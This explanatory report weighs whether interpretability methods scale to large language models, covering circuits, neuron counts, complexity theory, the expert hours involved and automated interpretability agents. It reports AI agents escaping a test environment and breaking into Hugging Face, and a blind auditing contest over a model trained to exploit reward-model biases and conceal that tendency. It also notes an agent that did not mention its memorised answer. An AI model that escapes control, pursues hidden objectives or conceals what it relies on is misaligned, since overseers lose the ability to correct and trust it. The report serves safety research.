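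The circuit for the name task in GPT-2 small has 26 heads, and the 45 components in Chinchilla include 32 heads. The number of heads to study therefore hardly grew, although Chinchilla is more than 500 times as large. But this comparison understates the work on Chinchilla, because the 45 components are only the last part of the mechanism, and 13 of them are whole neuron blocks, each with thousands of neurons that nobody examined separately.

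It was harder to establish what information the heads use. Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the heads represent an option's position in the list, such as "second item". They could reduce the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without losing performance on ordinary questions. They then tested this simplified version on changed prompts.

| Change to the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| Full stops or semicolons between the options | No significant difference |
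| Introductory sentence removed | No significant difference |
| Random capital letters as labels, such as O, E, B and P | The simplified heads recovered a third to a half of the loss |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 as labels | Chinchilla itself did badly, and the heads did not seem to contribute |

The test with numbers is weak evidence about the explanation, because the model showed hardly any correct behaviour to explain. The test with random letters is stronger evidence against it. The heads evidently respond partly to the letters A to D themselves, so anyone relying on the "position in a list" explanation would make wrong predictions about an exam with other labels. The researchers also could not satisfactorily explain why the two components with the largest direct effects mattered much less when patched.

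The methods for finding where a computation happens carried over from small models to Chinchilla, but the explanation of what the parts compute held only for a narrow range of prompts. Model size may not be the reason, because the name circuit in GPT-2 small also works less well when the order of the names changes. That circuit has almost the same number of heads as the one in Chinchilla.

### More neurons, but a smaller share

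The comparison of 23 open models by inneratom-ai covers a wider range of sizes, from 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The group counted how many neurons each model had to keep for each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%, as in Goodfire's test. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons and the largest needed 21.5%. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

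| Family | Sizes | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

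In all four families, the number of neurons needed grew more slowly than the number of parameters. Factors other than size also affect the number of neurons needed, since the smallest Granite model in the table needs more than the largest OLMo model.

Part of the growth may come from the way the test works. The test allows the loss to rise by 2.9%, which is a smaller absolute increase for a larger model because it usually starts with a lower loss. A model with a loss of 3.0 is allowed an increase of 0.087, while one with a loss of 2.0 is allowed only 0.058. The larger model therefore faces a stricter test and would need more neurons even if its computation were no more complicated.

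The counts also exceed what an investigator needs to explain one wrong answer, because they cover everything that keeps the model's prediction intact, including its grammar and the tone of the text. To explain why the asthma model gives "low" instead of "high", an investigator needs only the neurons that affect the relative probability of those two words, and there may be very few of them.

inneratom-ai is little known. The count appeared in its first post on the forum LessWrong, where it asked Goodfire in particular for criticism. Its trend is clearest in the 17 ordinary models. The other six are mixture-of-experts models, whose neurons may look more selective than they are because of the router's sorting. When the group compared two Granite models of this type, the larger one needed more neurons mostly because it had more layers. Since the largest open-weight models, such as Kimi K3, also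 use experts, nobody can simply extend the Gemma 3 trend to them.

### Whether size makes a neuron harder to read

A larger number of neurons would matter less if each were easier to understand. There was some reason to expect this, because a larger network can give more features a neuron of their own. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested the idea in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, using nine image models with between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters, some trained on 1 million images and others on 400 million.

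The researchers picked about 84 units at random from each model. In an image network, a unit is usually a detector that the network applies across the whole picture. Paid participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two further images activated it more. When the examples were real photographs, participants were right about 80% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. They did no better on any of the newer models than on GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014, and they did worse on the two most recent designs.

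Even the 80% was partly due to easy questions. Each question used the two images that activated the unit most and least in the whole collection. When Zimmermann and colleagues replaced them with slightly less extreme images, performance dropped sharply. The participants could recognise what activated a unit most, but they understood its general behaviour much less well.

GoogLeNet is another name for InceptionV1, the model whose last layer Cammarata made almost entirely readable in 2026 by improving the design. The two findings conflict over whether newer designs help, but they come from different tests. Zimmermann and colleagues asked untrained people to judge units from many layers after seeing 18 images, whereas Cammarata's figure comes from specialists with better tools and covers one layer. The two studies agree about size more than they appear to, because neither found that extra parameters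 alone make a neuron readable. The 2023 result is also little evidence about current language models, since its largest network had fewer parameters than GPT-2 small.

Having people rate a model's units quickly becomes expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that rating all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. At that price per unit, rating the 1.3 million neurons of the largest Gemma 3 model would cost nearly $5 million. A follow-up paper, *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024), introduced an automatic score for image models that agrees well with human ratings. For these models, scoring every unit now mainly takes computing power.

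### The range of inputs

The difficulty of explaining a model depends heavily on which inputs the explanation has to cover. Lieberum and colleagues changed the labels, separators and introduction of their prompts one at a time. Including the originals, they used four kinds of label, three separators and two introductions, which can be combined into 24 formats for a single exam question. A general-purpose model receives inputs that differ in far more ways.

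An explanation of what a neuron responds to can fit one collection of text and fail on another. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott in AI Frontiers, describes a 2021 study of the language model BERT. Researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that activated one neuron most strongly. In a second collection of sentences, the pattern disappeared and the neuron responded most to entirely different kinds of sentence.

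testingthewaters asks for the new work on readable neurons to face several unusual kinds of text:

- invented rules that the model must work out from examples in the prompt
- strings of nonsense
- rare tokens known to make models behave oddly
- documents that developers emphasise in training, such as a statement of the model's values
- prompts that try to get around its safety training

For each of these, the post proposes a simple test of whether the explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt would. The standard is demanding, and an accurate description of a neuron could easily fail it.

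As models become more capable, there are more behaviours to study. The smaller versions of Chinchilla could not choose the letter of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, so nobody could study that behaviour in them. Barez and colleagues warn that what they call the "interpretability gap", the distance between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, may widen as models grow.

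The widest gap is probably in long tasks that models carry out on their own. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that investigators from METR and Redwood Research had about 1,300 transcripts to work from, and that METR's 91-page report never mentions activations. The main model was not available for further questions. Nobody seems to have examined its internals, so the case does not show that the methods for doing so failed. But the paper also quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in 2025 that most techniques struggle with "large models, complex environments, agentic behaviour and long chains of thought".

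An attribution graph explains one token. If 1,300 transcripts had only 1,000 tokens each, explaining every token would take 1.3 million graphs, so an investigator would have to know which few tokens mattered before starting. In Anthropic's experience, only about a quarter of prompts gave a satisfying graph.

### What complexity theory rules out

Some limits would remain even with unlimited patience and good judgement. Complexity theory studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with its size. If every extra component doubles the time, the problem soon becomes too large for any computer. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which can form about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets, so nobody can find its smallest circuit by testing every subset.

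Explaining a simple model's answer takes less computation than explaining a multi-layer network's, according to *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020). Consider a model that adds up its inputs and answers "yes" if the total is at least 6. Its four inputs contribute 5, 3, 2 and 1, and each would contribute 0 if it were absent. To find the fewest inputs that guarantee a "yes", a program can add the largest contributions first until the total reaches 6, which here takes only the 5 and the 3. In a network with several layers, the effect of one input depends on the others, so the inputs can't be ranked this way and the general problem is far harder.

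In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) asked similar questions about circuits in multilayer perceptrons, which are stacks of layers like the neuron blocks in a transformer. A local question is whether some circuit of at most a given size produces the network's answer for one input. This problem is NP-complete, so no method can solve every case efficiently unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. A global question requires the circuit to agree with the network on every possible input. It is harder still, because checking even one proposed circuit may involve an enormous number of inputs.

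Many of these questions remain intractable even when the network has few layers or the circuit is small, and finding the usual kinds of approximate answer is also intractable in general.

Adolfi and colleagues did find useful problems that a computer can always solve quickly. One is finding a quasi-minimal circuit for a given input, which is a circuit that gives the right answer and contains at least one component whose removal breaks it. A program can list the components in any order and remove them from the front. The full network gives the answer and the empty one does not, so at some point removing one more component must change the result. The program tests the halfway point, then the middle of whichever half contains a change, and so on. This takes about eight tests with 144 heads and about 13 with Chinchilla's 5,120.

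Quasi-minimality is a weak guarantee, because it ensures only that at least one component of the circuit matters. In a quasi-minimal circuit with 100 components, the other 99 may do nothing. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which develops methods for finding circuits with provable guarantees, distinguishes several grades of minimality between this and the smallest possible circuit, so investigators can choose to do more work for a stronger guarantee.

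These results concern the worst case, so the work may be easier in practice than they suggest. A network built to defeat a search may look nothing like one produced by training. Programs that schedule flights or check computer chips routinely solve large problems of the same formal type, and Adolfi and colleagues show how to convert some circuit questions into forms that such well-understood methods can handle. Researchers also accept approximate answers, because a circuit that reproduces 90% of a behaviour on a few hundred prompts can be useful for a repair even if a smaller one exists.

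Finding the smallest circuit is already infeasible in GPT-2 small, so the theory does not show that the methods stop working above a certain size. The results mean that no fast method is guaranteed to find the smallest circuit every time, and that an investigator with a larger model will have fewer ways to notice when a method has missed it.

### Whether a short explanation exists

Hendrycks and Hiscott make the more fundamental objection that an advanced model may be too complex to summarise in a form a person can grasp. Its parameters take up terabytes, while a person can hold perhaps a paragraph in mind, less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, people could replace the model with something vastly smaller. They quote Geoffrey Hinton's 2018 remark that if there were simple rules for recognising pedestrians, the problem would have been solved long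 ago.

They also argue that a summary leaves out how a model handles unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. Much of a model's complexity deals with these cases, for which no simple rule works. On this view, researchers should study large patterns of activity, as meteorologists study weather systems instead of molecules.

The argument about length is convincing for a complete explanation. A one-kilobyte description of Kimi K3 would be more than five billion times shorter than the model. Even if one sentence could describe each of the 1.3 million neurons in the largest Gemma 3 model, a person reading a sentence every ten seconds would need nearly two working years to read them all, and the sentences would not describe how the neurons work together.

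Someone looking for a fault needs to explain only one failure, not the whole model. For example, the partial explanation of why Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a wrong citation fits in one sentence, and a developer can test it.

A long explanation can also be usable. No engineer remembers all the code of a large operating system, but engineers find bugs by searching it and reading the relevant part. A catalogue of a million neurons could work in the same way if the descriptions were reliable and the connections were easy to follow, but neither is true yet for large models.

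The leading laboratories have partly accepted the objection. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a change at Anthropic on 3 December like the one in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team used to aim mainly to understand a model's mechanisms fully. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety at once or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey does not conclude that looking inside models matters less. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, so reading what a model writes may reveal less of what it is doing.

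The objection about unusual cases is harder to answer. It is stronger against a claim that a model has no hidden faults than against an attempt to locate a known one. An investigator can start from a failure that has already happened, without needing a summary that predicted it. But if nobody has seen the failure yet, a short description of the model's usual behaviour may omit the part that will go wrong.

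Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the Chinchilla study as evidence that the methods scale badly, and say that its explanation weakened when the format of the task changed slightly. The explanation did weaken when the labels changed, but changing the separators or the introduction made no significant difference.

### How 90% and 0.01% can both be right

Jacob Hilton's figure of less than 0.01%, reported in *Media Monitor*, measures something different from Cammarata's 90%. Counting connections gives an idea of how much two such figures can differ.

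GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons. A neuron in one layer can affect any neuron in a later layer through the residual stream, so there are about 623 million possible direct connections. Someone who had correctly described 90% of the neurons, and worked out what one connection from each of them does, would understand about 33,000 connections, or 0.005% of the total. The same achievement in the largest Gemma 3 model would cover only about 0.00014%, because the number of connections grows roughly with the square of the number of neurons.

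This calculation illustrates how the figures could fit together, but Hilton did not reach 0.01% this way. It also exaggerates how little people understand, since most connections probably have almost no effect on any given answer. If researchers weighted each connection by its effect, the share they understood could be much higher. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out attention heads and all combinations of three or more neurons.

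The chance of finding a particular fault depends on how many of the connections behind the wrong answer an investigator can identify and test, so neither percentage measures it. In the asthma model, the investigator might need to identify and test only one connection, between a neuron that responds to "asthma" and another that adds "low risk".

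## The people, skills and hours required

Finding the one connection that makes the asthma model output "low", and showing that it is the cause, requires knowledge of medicine, software, network training and experimental design. One person can do all of this on a small model, but the larger published investigations divide the work among many people, so it makes sense to test the claim about skilled labour one job at a time.

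### Five jobs in an investigation

| Job | Main skill | A typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing prompts | Knowledge of the subject the model writes about | The two prompts differ in more than the suspected cause |
| Getting access to activations | Software engineering | The program records the wrong layer or position |
| Training a dictionary | Experience of training large networks | Several distinct features merge into one |
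| Reading features | Practice, and familiarity with the model | A label fits the sample texts but not the prompt in question |
| Designing controls | Experimental method | The test would give the same result if the explanation were wrong |

The subject expert is easy to overlook. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, argue that only such an expert can finally decide whether a pattern is spurious. Anyone can see that a hospital's tag on an X-ray has no bearing on a patient's age, but it takes a doctor to suspect that "asthma means low risk" reflects how hospitals treated those patients.

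Engineers have to record activations from every layer, store them and feed them to the dictionary during training. Ameisen and colleagues spread the features of their cross-layer transcoders over many processors. Cross-layer transcoders move far more data between processors than ordinary transcoders do for the same amount of arithmetic on each, so the engineers spend their time on the network connections. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one on a single H100, an Nvidia processor for AI, would take about 210 hours for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter model. With eight H100s, training would take about a day and 20 days respectively. They chose some of the training settings from experience, for example by aiming for a number of active features that had produced readable graphs before.

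Interpreting the features took more judgement. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human labels more reliable. They also tried to group features automatically, but no method handled every case. When they traced how a model completes an acronym, three features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym, so the researchers treated the three features as one. On another prompt, the same features might need to be kept separate.

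A control can also look more convincing than it is. To test a graph, Lindsey and colleagues changed a group of features over a range of layers and measured the effect on the others. Their procedure holds the earlier layers at fixed values, so some of the effects there are certain to agree with the graph, and someone who didn't know this might count them as evidence. They therefore relied mainly on changes in the model's output. They also settled their labels and groups before running the tests, so that the results could not influence the labels.

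### Hours to read one attribution graph

Even after pruning, an attribution graph can have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. According to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained person can spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has a clear overall picture within one to two hours. Checking that picture can take longer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, says the work takes a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words.

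These estimates are the tool builders' impressions, not timed measurements. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their interface takes some time to master. The estimates also apply only when the method works, which it did for about a quarter of their prompts. If an unsuccessful graph took as long as a successful one, each useful graph would require four to eight hours of work, including the failed attempts. The true figure is probably lower, because a reader may recognise some failures quickly.

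One graph is rarely enough, since a fault may look different on another prompt. Twenty useful graphs at four to eight hours each would take 80 to 160 hours, or two to four working weeks, before any checking. This is a lot of expert time for one fault, but Lindsey and colleagues compare it with starting a research project from scratch, which takes much longer. Most of the effort goes into training the transcoder and building the interface at the start, and later investigations of the same model can reuse both.

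### A blind contest between four teams

The best measurement of expert time comes from a contest in which four teams looked for a fault that other researchers had planted in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes how they prepared the model.

Researchers trained a language model on invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. These biases included a preference for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases. It began to exploit the other five as well, which was strong evidence that it had learned a general tendency to do whatever reward models were supposed to like. Further training taught it not to reveal this tendency.

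The auditors knew none of this and had about a day for open investigation. The organisers would then ask them to explain one odd behaviour, the model's habit of ending its poems with a stanza about the poem itself. To succeed, a team had to attribute this habit to the reward-model biases and name more than 90% of those biases. Three of the teams received training data that included 4.5 million passages of general text, about 450 of which were the invented documents.

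| Team | Access | Hours with somebody at work | Total researcher-hours | Found the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parameters, training data, SAEs | 1.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Parameters, training data, SAEs | 11 | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Parameters, training data, no SAEs | 6 | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Prompts and outputs only | 14 or more | 70 or more | No |

The hours cover the time a team took to discover that the model knew about the biases. After that, the team could get the full list by reading the documents or asking the model.

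Team 1 succeeded through the work of one researcher, who gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at the features active on the full stop. After examining almost 200 features, the researcher reached one for reward-model biases, and the passages that activated it most led to the invented documents. Marks and colleagues later found that looking at the word "behaviors" would have worked much better.

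Team 2 began by talking to the model and listing its odd behaviours. It found a feature that became active when an answer suddenly changed course, for instance to recommend a film. Similar features led the team to some training examples in which the organisers had failed to remove the tags for a hidden scratchpad. The team used the tags to draw out more odd behaviours, then listed them in one prompt. The eighth most active feature on that prompt concerned reward-model biases.

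Team 3 had the model's parameters but never used them. It wrote the beginning of the model's answer as private notes about what not to mention, then let the model continue. Among hundreds of continuations, the team noticed references to reward models and to an invented Oxford study. It was about to search the training data for these terms when it found an invented document by luck. The team had searched for a fictional person's name from one training example, and the document contained the same name.

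Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. It came close at times. When the team asked the model to rate its own sycophancy, for example, the average answer was 8.5 out of 10. But the team could not rule out that someone had trained the model directly to show each odd behaviour. Checking the training data would have settled this for many of the behaviours.

The table doesn't show how much of the time went into false leads. Two teams investigated why the model treated the current year as 2025, which had nothing to do with the fault. Others searched for coded messages in the atomic numbers that it kept adding to its answers.

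The 1.5-hour figure is a best case. Teams 1 and 2 started as one team, but an auditor in New York solved the problem before most of the others, who were in California, had woken up. The organisers then split the team, so Team 1's time is that of the fastest member of a larger group, selected after the result was known. Both teams were allowed to train SAEs before the contest, and the table presumably excludes that work.

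### Looking inside the model or searching its training data

All three successful teams identified the cause by finding the invented documents. Marks and colleagues later tested whether a search of the training data could have found them without an SAE. They entered team 1's sentence into a semantic search, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to a query. An invented document ranked 20th, so someone reading the results in order would have checked far fewer items than the researcher who went through almost 200 features.

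The search used a small separate model and no information from inside the audited one. Team 1's success is therefore weak evidence that the SAE revealed something hidden in the model. The feature may have responded to text about AI systems that behave badly, which the search also found.

SAEs did better when the auditor had an example of the behaviour but no idea of its cause. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), the example is an omelette recipe with chocolate in it. Searching the training data for similar text only produces more recipes. But some of the features active while the model writes the recipe represent reward-model biases, and turning these up or down can show whether they affect the recipe, which a search of the training data cannot do. However, the people who ran these comparisons already knew the cause, and they had to choose carefully how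 far to turn the features up or down to get useful results.

Comparing teams 3 and 4 gives a better idea of what mattered most, because neither looked inside the model and their access differed mainly in the training data. The comparison isn't clean, because team 4's researchers came from outside Anthropic. Marks and colleagues add that documents stating the cause outright may have made the task unrealistically easy for the teams that had them. They conclude that interpretability can in principle help such audits, but that it would take more blind contests to show that it does in practice.

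The contest shows that access to data can matter more than labour, since at least 70 hours of researchers' time did not make up for the missing data. It gives little evidence about how much skill the work requires, because no team of beginners took part.

### When people misread the explanations

Trials with wider groups of people come closer to answering that question. Most date from 2020 to 2023 and tested older kinds of explanation, so they are outdated as evidence about features and circuits. They are still useful evidence about how people use explanations.

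In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use two standard tools on models that predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The models were not deep networks, and one was of a type designed to be easy to read. Each participant received a prepared notebook and a tutorial. The researchers had planted problems in the data that six other data scientists had described as common in their work.

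| Problem | Participants who identified it |
|---|---|
| Data from 1994 might not suit the present | 10 of 11 |
| Hard to find improvements from 20 wrong predictions | 8 of 11 |
| Missing ages filled in with the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Education recorded twice, in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary groups | 3 of 11 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |

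The problem with ages appeared in the charts as a jump in predicted income at 38. In a larger follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, few could accurately describe what the charts showed, and some trusted the tools partly because they were publicly available. Participants tended to favour putting a model into use even after noticing something suspicious, or when the researchers had deliberately made the explanations nonsensical. More experienced data scientists did this less. Kaur et al. (2024) cite several studies in which practitioners and members of the public also misused or over-trusted such tools.

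Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested image classifiers, which are deep networks. They asked 54 people to imagine checking products for a company that sells such models. Participants saw pictures of dogs, the model's guesses at the breed, and saliency maps. They then rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend the model for sale. The median ratings for three types of map were:

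| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With Integrated Gradients, participants gave the same median rating to the sound model and the one that relied on the background. Most noticed that the maps did not highlight what they expected, but they did not clearly reject the model. They did reject the model trained on wrong labels, mainly because they could see that its answers were wrong. A hidden fault is therefore harder to find when the model's answers look right. Adebayo and colleagues caution that participants might respond differently if they knew nothing about the subject.

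In a 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues tested 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. They told one group which misleading patterns the model might rely on and left the other group to find them. Participants saw a saliency map, a ranking of influential training examples, a test of named concepts, or only the model's predictions. Without this warning, participants did not reliably detect the problem, whichever tool they used. With it, only the test of named concepts helped, and only when the pattern was visible in the picture. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown patterns after all, but it measures this with a computed score instead of asking people to find them.

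*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger trial. The researchers planted 12 faults in an image classifier. One made it label pictures containing a fork as cicadas, and another made it label pictures containing a smiley face as bullfrogs. Nine tools then generated or selected pictures meant to reveal what triggered each fault. The researchers divided 1,000 people into ten groups, one for each tool and one that saw the pictures from all nine. Each person tried to pick the right trigger from eight options.

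Someone guessing which of eight options was the planted trigger would be right 12.5% of the time. No single tool raised the average above 50%, and none worked reliably when the trigger was a change in the style of the whole picture. Pictures based on neurons inside the network helped less than pictures based on the output for the wrong label. Showing people the results of all nine tools gave the best average, though not by a statistically significant margin. Casper and colleagues think real faults may be harder to find, because planted ones tend to be unusually strong. People investigating real faults also have no list of eight options to choose from.

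More recent evidence is thinner. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) reports six sessions with computer science graduate students. The students worked on networks that predict through human-named concepts, and marked the concepts the model should not rely on. This task is more natural than reading a saliency map, but we can't tell from six volunteers with similar training how much expertise matters.

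The trials suggest that people struggle most with forming a suspicion about a fault and acting on it. Untrained participants in Zimmermann and colleagues' study could usually recognise what activated a single unit, at least in easy cases, so some of the interpretation does not need specialists. But in the auditing contest, Marks and colleagues found that searching the training data worked mainly for people who already had a rough idea of the problem.

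### Who does the work, and how newcomers can start

The two Anthropic papers that introduced attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku have the same 27 authors. *Circuit Tracing* lists contributions to methods, infrastructure, the interactive interface and case studies separately, so reading graphs was only part of the work. The authors also thank the teams that trained the models and ran the computing cluster. When the papers came out in March 2025, Anthropic was recruiting research scientists and research engineers for its interpretability team.

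The auditing paper has 35 authors. Five of them came from ML Alignment and Theory Scholars, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors.

Author lists show that a large investigation involves dozens of people with different skills, but they give only a rough headcount because they can include people who contributed briefly and leave out supporting staff. Whether such people are scarce also depends on how many others could do the work and how quickly newcomers can learn it.

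Some newcomers have learned quickly under supervision. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, two members of Anthropic's fellowship programme, developed the library that Anthropic released for making attribution graphs on open-weight models. Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, lead authors on the two papers, mentored them. Shone and Dunlap were also fellows when they did their study of neurons. People who win such places are not typical beginners, but these cases suggest that useful work does not always require a long career in the field.

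With the library and a published transcoder, a newcomer can make a graph of a small model's answer without first training a dictionary. Anthropic also used Neuronpedia to share graphs it had not yet analysed, and invited others to find interesting circuits in them. These resources remove much of the engineering and most of the initial expense.

A newcomer still has to decide which pair of prompts isolates the fault, which features belong together, and when a graph contains too much error to be worth reading. They also need to devise a test that could disprove their explanation. Easy access to a tool does not give them this judgement. Kaur and colleagues' participants had a working tool, a tutorial and a prepared notebook, but 10 of the 11 missed an employer listed under three names.

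## Handing the analysis to AI agents

An AI system might supply some of the judgement that a newcomer lacks. Researchers have gradually given AI systems more of the work, from describing single neurons to carrying out whole investigations by 2025. An interpretability agent is an AI system that plans and runs its own experiments on another network's internals.

### Explain, simulate and score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. This was the OpenAI project that Cammarata later recalled as discouraging. Its pipeline had three steps for each neuron:

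1. GPT-4 received the 20 texts, out of 50,000, that activated the neuron most, together with the activation at each token. It wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
2. GPT-4 then received only the explanation and some text, and predicted the neuron's activation at every token.
3. A program compared the predicted activations with the real ones.

The usual score was the correlation between the two sets of activations, which is 1 for a perfect match and close to 0 if the explanation is useless. The researchers also had a better but more expensive measure, which puts the predicted activations into the model in place of the real ones:

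ablation score = 1 − D(predicted) / D(average)

D(predicted) is how far the model's output probabilities move after this replacement. D(average) is how far they move when the neuron outputs only its average activation. If the two are 0.02 and 0.05, the score is 1 − 0.02/0.05, or 0.6.

The correlation scores were low. A little over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI said in its announcement of the work, which has the same title, that most of these neurons were not very interesting. Atkinson and Feucht's class notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), give an average score of 0.147 for layer 10. That average is for a mixture of strongly activating and random texts, which gave higher scores than random texts alone.

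Larger models wrote somewhat better explanations, though GPT-4's were still worse than those people wrote. But explanations scored much lower when the model being explained was larger, possibly because later layers are harder to explain. On this evidence, automation would have worked worst on the largest models, where people most needed it.

Bills and colleagues raised the average score in layer 10 to 0.718 by explaining directions in the activations instead of individual neurons. They started with a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the direction to fit the explanation better, and repeated. The higher score is less impressive than it looks, because the procedure doesn't require the model being studied to use the resulting direction.

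A description that is too broad can also score highly. EleutherAI, a research group that has tested other ways of scoring, points out that GPT-4 could predict activity on the word "stop" in every context and still achieve a high correlation, even if the feature responds only in some. Suppose that "stop" appears five times in 1,000 tokens, and the feature activates on four of them and on no other tokens. The explanation "the word stop" would then have a correlation of 0.89. An investigator who relied on it would expect the feature to respond to "stop" in every context, including text about traffic signs.

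In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested OpenAI's explanations more strictly. They checked whether each neuron activated on every text that referred to the stated concept and on no others, and whether changing the neuron changed how the model handled the concept. Even GPT-4's highest-confidence explanations had high error rates, and changing the neurons they described had little or no effect on how the model handled the concept.

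Later systems also ran experiments. Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA, an agent that studies image networks. It generates or edits pictures, looks at the activations they produce, and proposes further tests. For artificial neurons whose function the researchers knew, human judges marginally preferred MAIA's descriptions to those written by people. *Automating interpretability with agents* applies a similar cycle to SAE features. The agent forms a hypothesis, writes texts that should and should not activate the feature, increases the feature's activation to see the effect, and revises the description. The process costs $0.39 to $1.70 per feature.

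### Descriptions that predict when a neuron fires

The agents that Tigges and colleagues used in 2026 did much better on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with more than 20 times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL. The agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, and a separate judge model used these descriptions in three tests. The judge distinguished texts that made a neuron fire from random texts with 95% accuracy. It predicted activations token by token well enough to recover 73% of the restorable damage from switching the neuron off. It also wrote texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

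The 95% figure depends on the comparison with random text. Suppose a neuron fires only on texts about Colorado, and an agent describes it as responding to American states. In a test with 50 texts that activate the neuron and 50 random ones, three of which mention a state, the judge would sort 97 of the 100 correctly. If the random texts were replaced with texts about Utah and Texas, it would sort only 50 correctly. Sorting whole texts is also easier than predicting each activation, as EleutherAI notes.

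The 73% is a more demanding result, but it is a share of only the damage that the test could have restored. If switching off a neuron raised the loss by 0.010, and perfect predictions could undo 0.006 of that, a 73% recovery would undo about 0.0044, or 44% of the total. The figure also applies only to strong activations. Tigges and colleagues test activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd because they find that neurons have most of their influence there. The description could therefore leave out a fault that works through weaker activations.

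Writing a text that makes a neuron fire very strongly is good evidence that the description captures the neuron's main function, but weaker evidence about rare functions, such as the Colorado neuron's response to tornadoes. None of the three tests involves explaining a wrong answer, which would require the agent to follow the connections between neurons.

### Explaining the parts of a circuit

Automatic circuit searches such as MechRL leave a person to work out what each component does. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) gave that job to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1. The agent received 20 prompts and the list of components in a known circuit. It could read attention patterns, apply the logit lens and run activation patching on prompts it had written. In each round it proposed three to five hypotheses and chose experiments to distinguish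 between them. It averaged 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds per component.

The agent's descriptions of six circuits often agreed with the explanations people had already published, though not consistently. But a much simpler system did about as well. It gave the same language model a fixed set of results and asked it to explain the circuit without running further experiments.

Claude had memorised the circuit for the name task, which is one reason not to trust either result. When asked directly, it listed the individual heads and their functions without running anything. It had not mentioned this during the analysis, and most of its explanations did not use the original paper's vocabulary. To see how much it relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with scrambled ones. Accuracy fell substantially once more than 70% of the mixture was noise, so the agent was using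 the evidence to some extent. With less noise, accuracy hardly changed, perhaps because the agent could still detect the pattern or perhaps because it remembered the answer.

The published explanations were not always a reliable standard either. One paper had called a head in the small model Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", but the agent's experiments did not consistently support this. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases, so it would have been unfair to mark the agent wrong for disagreeing.

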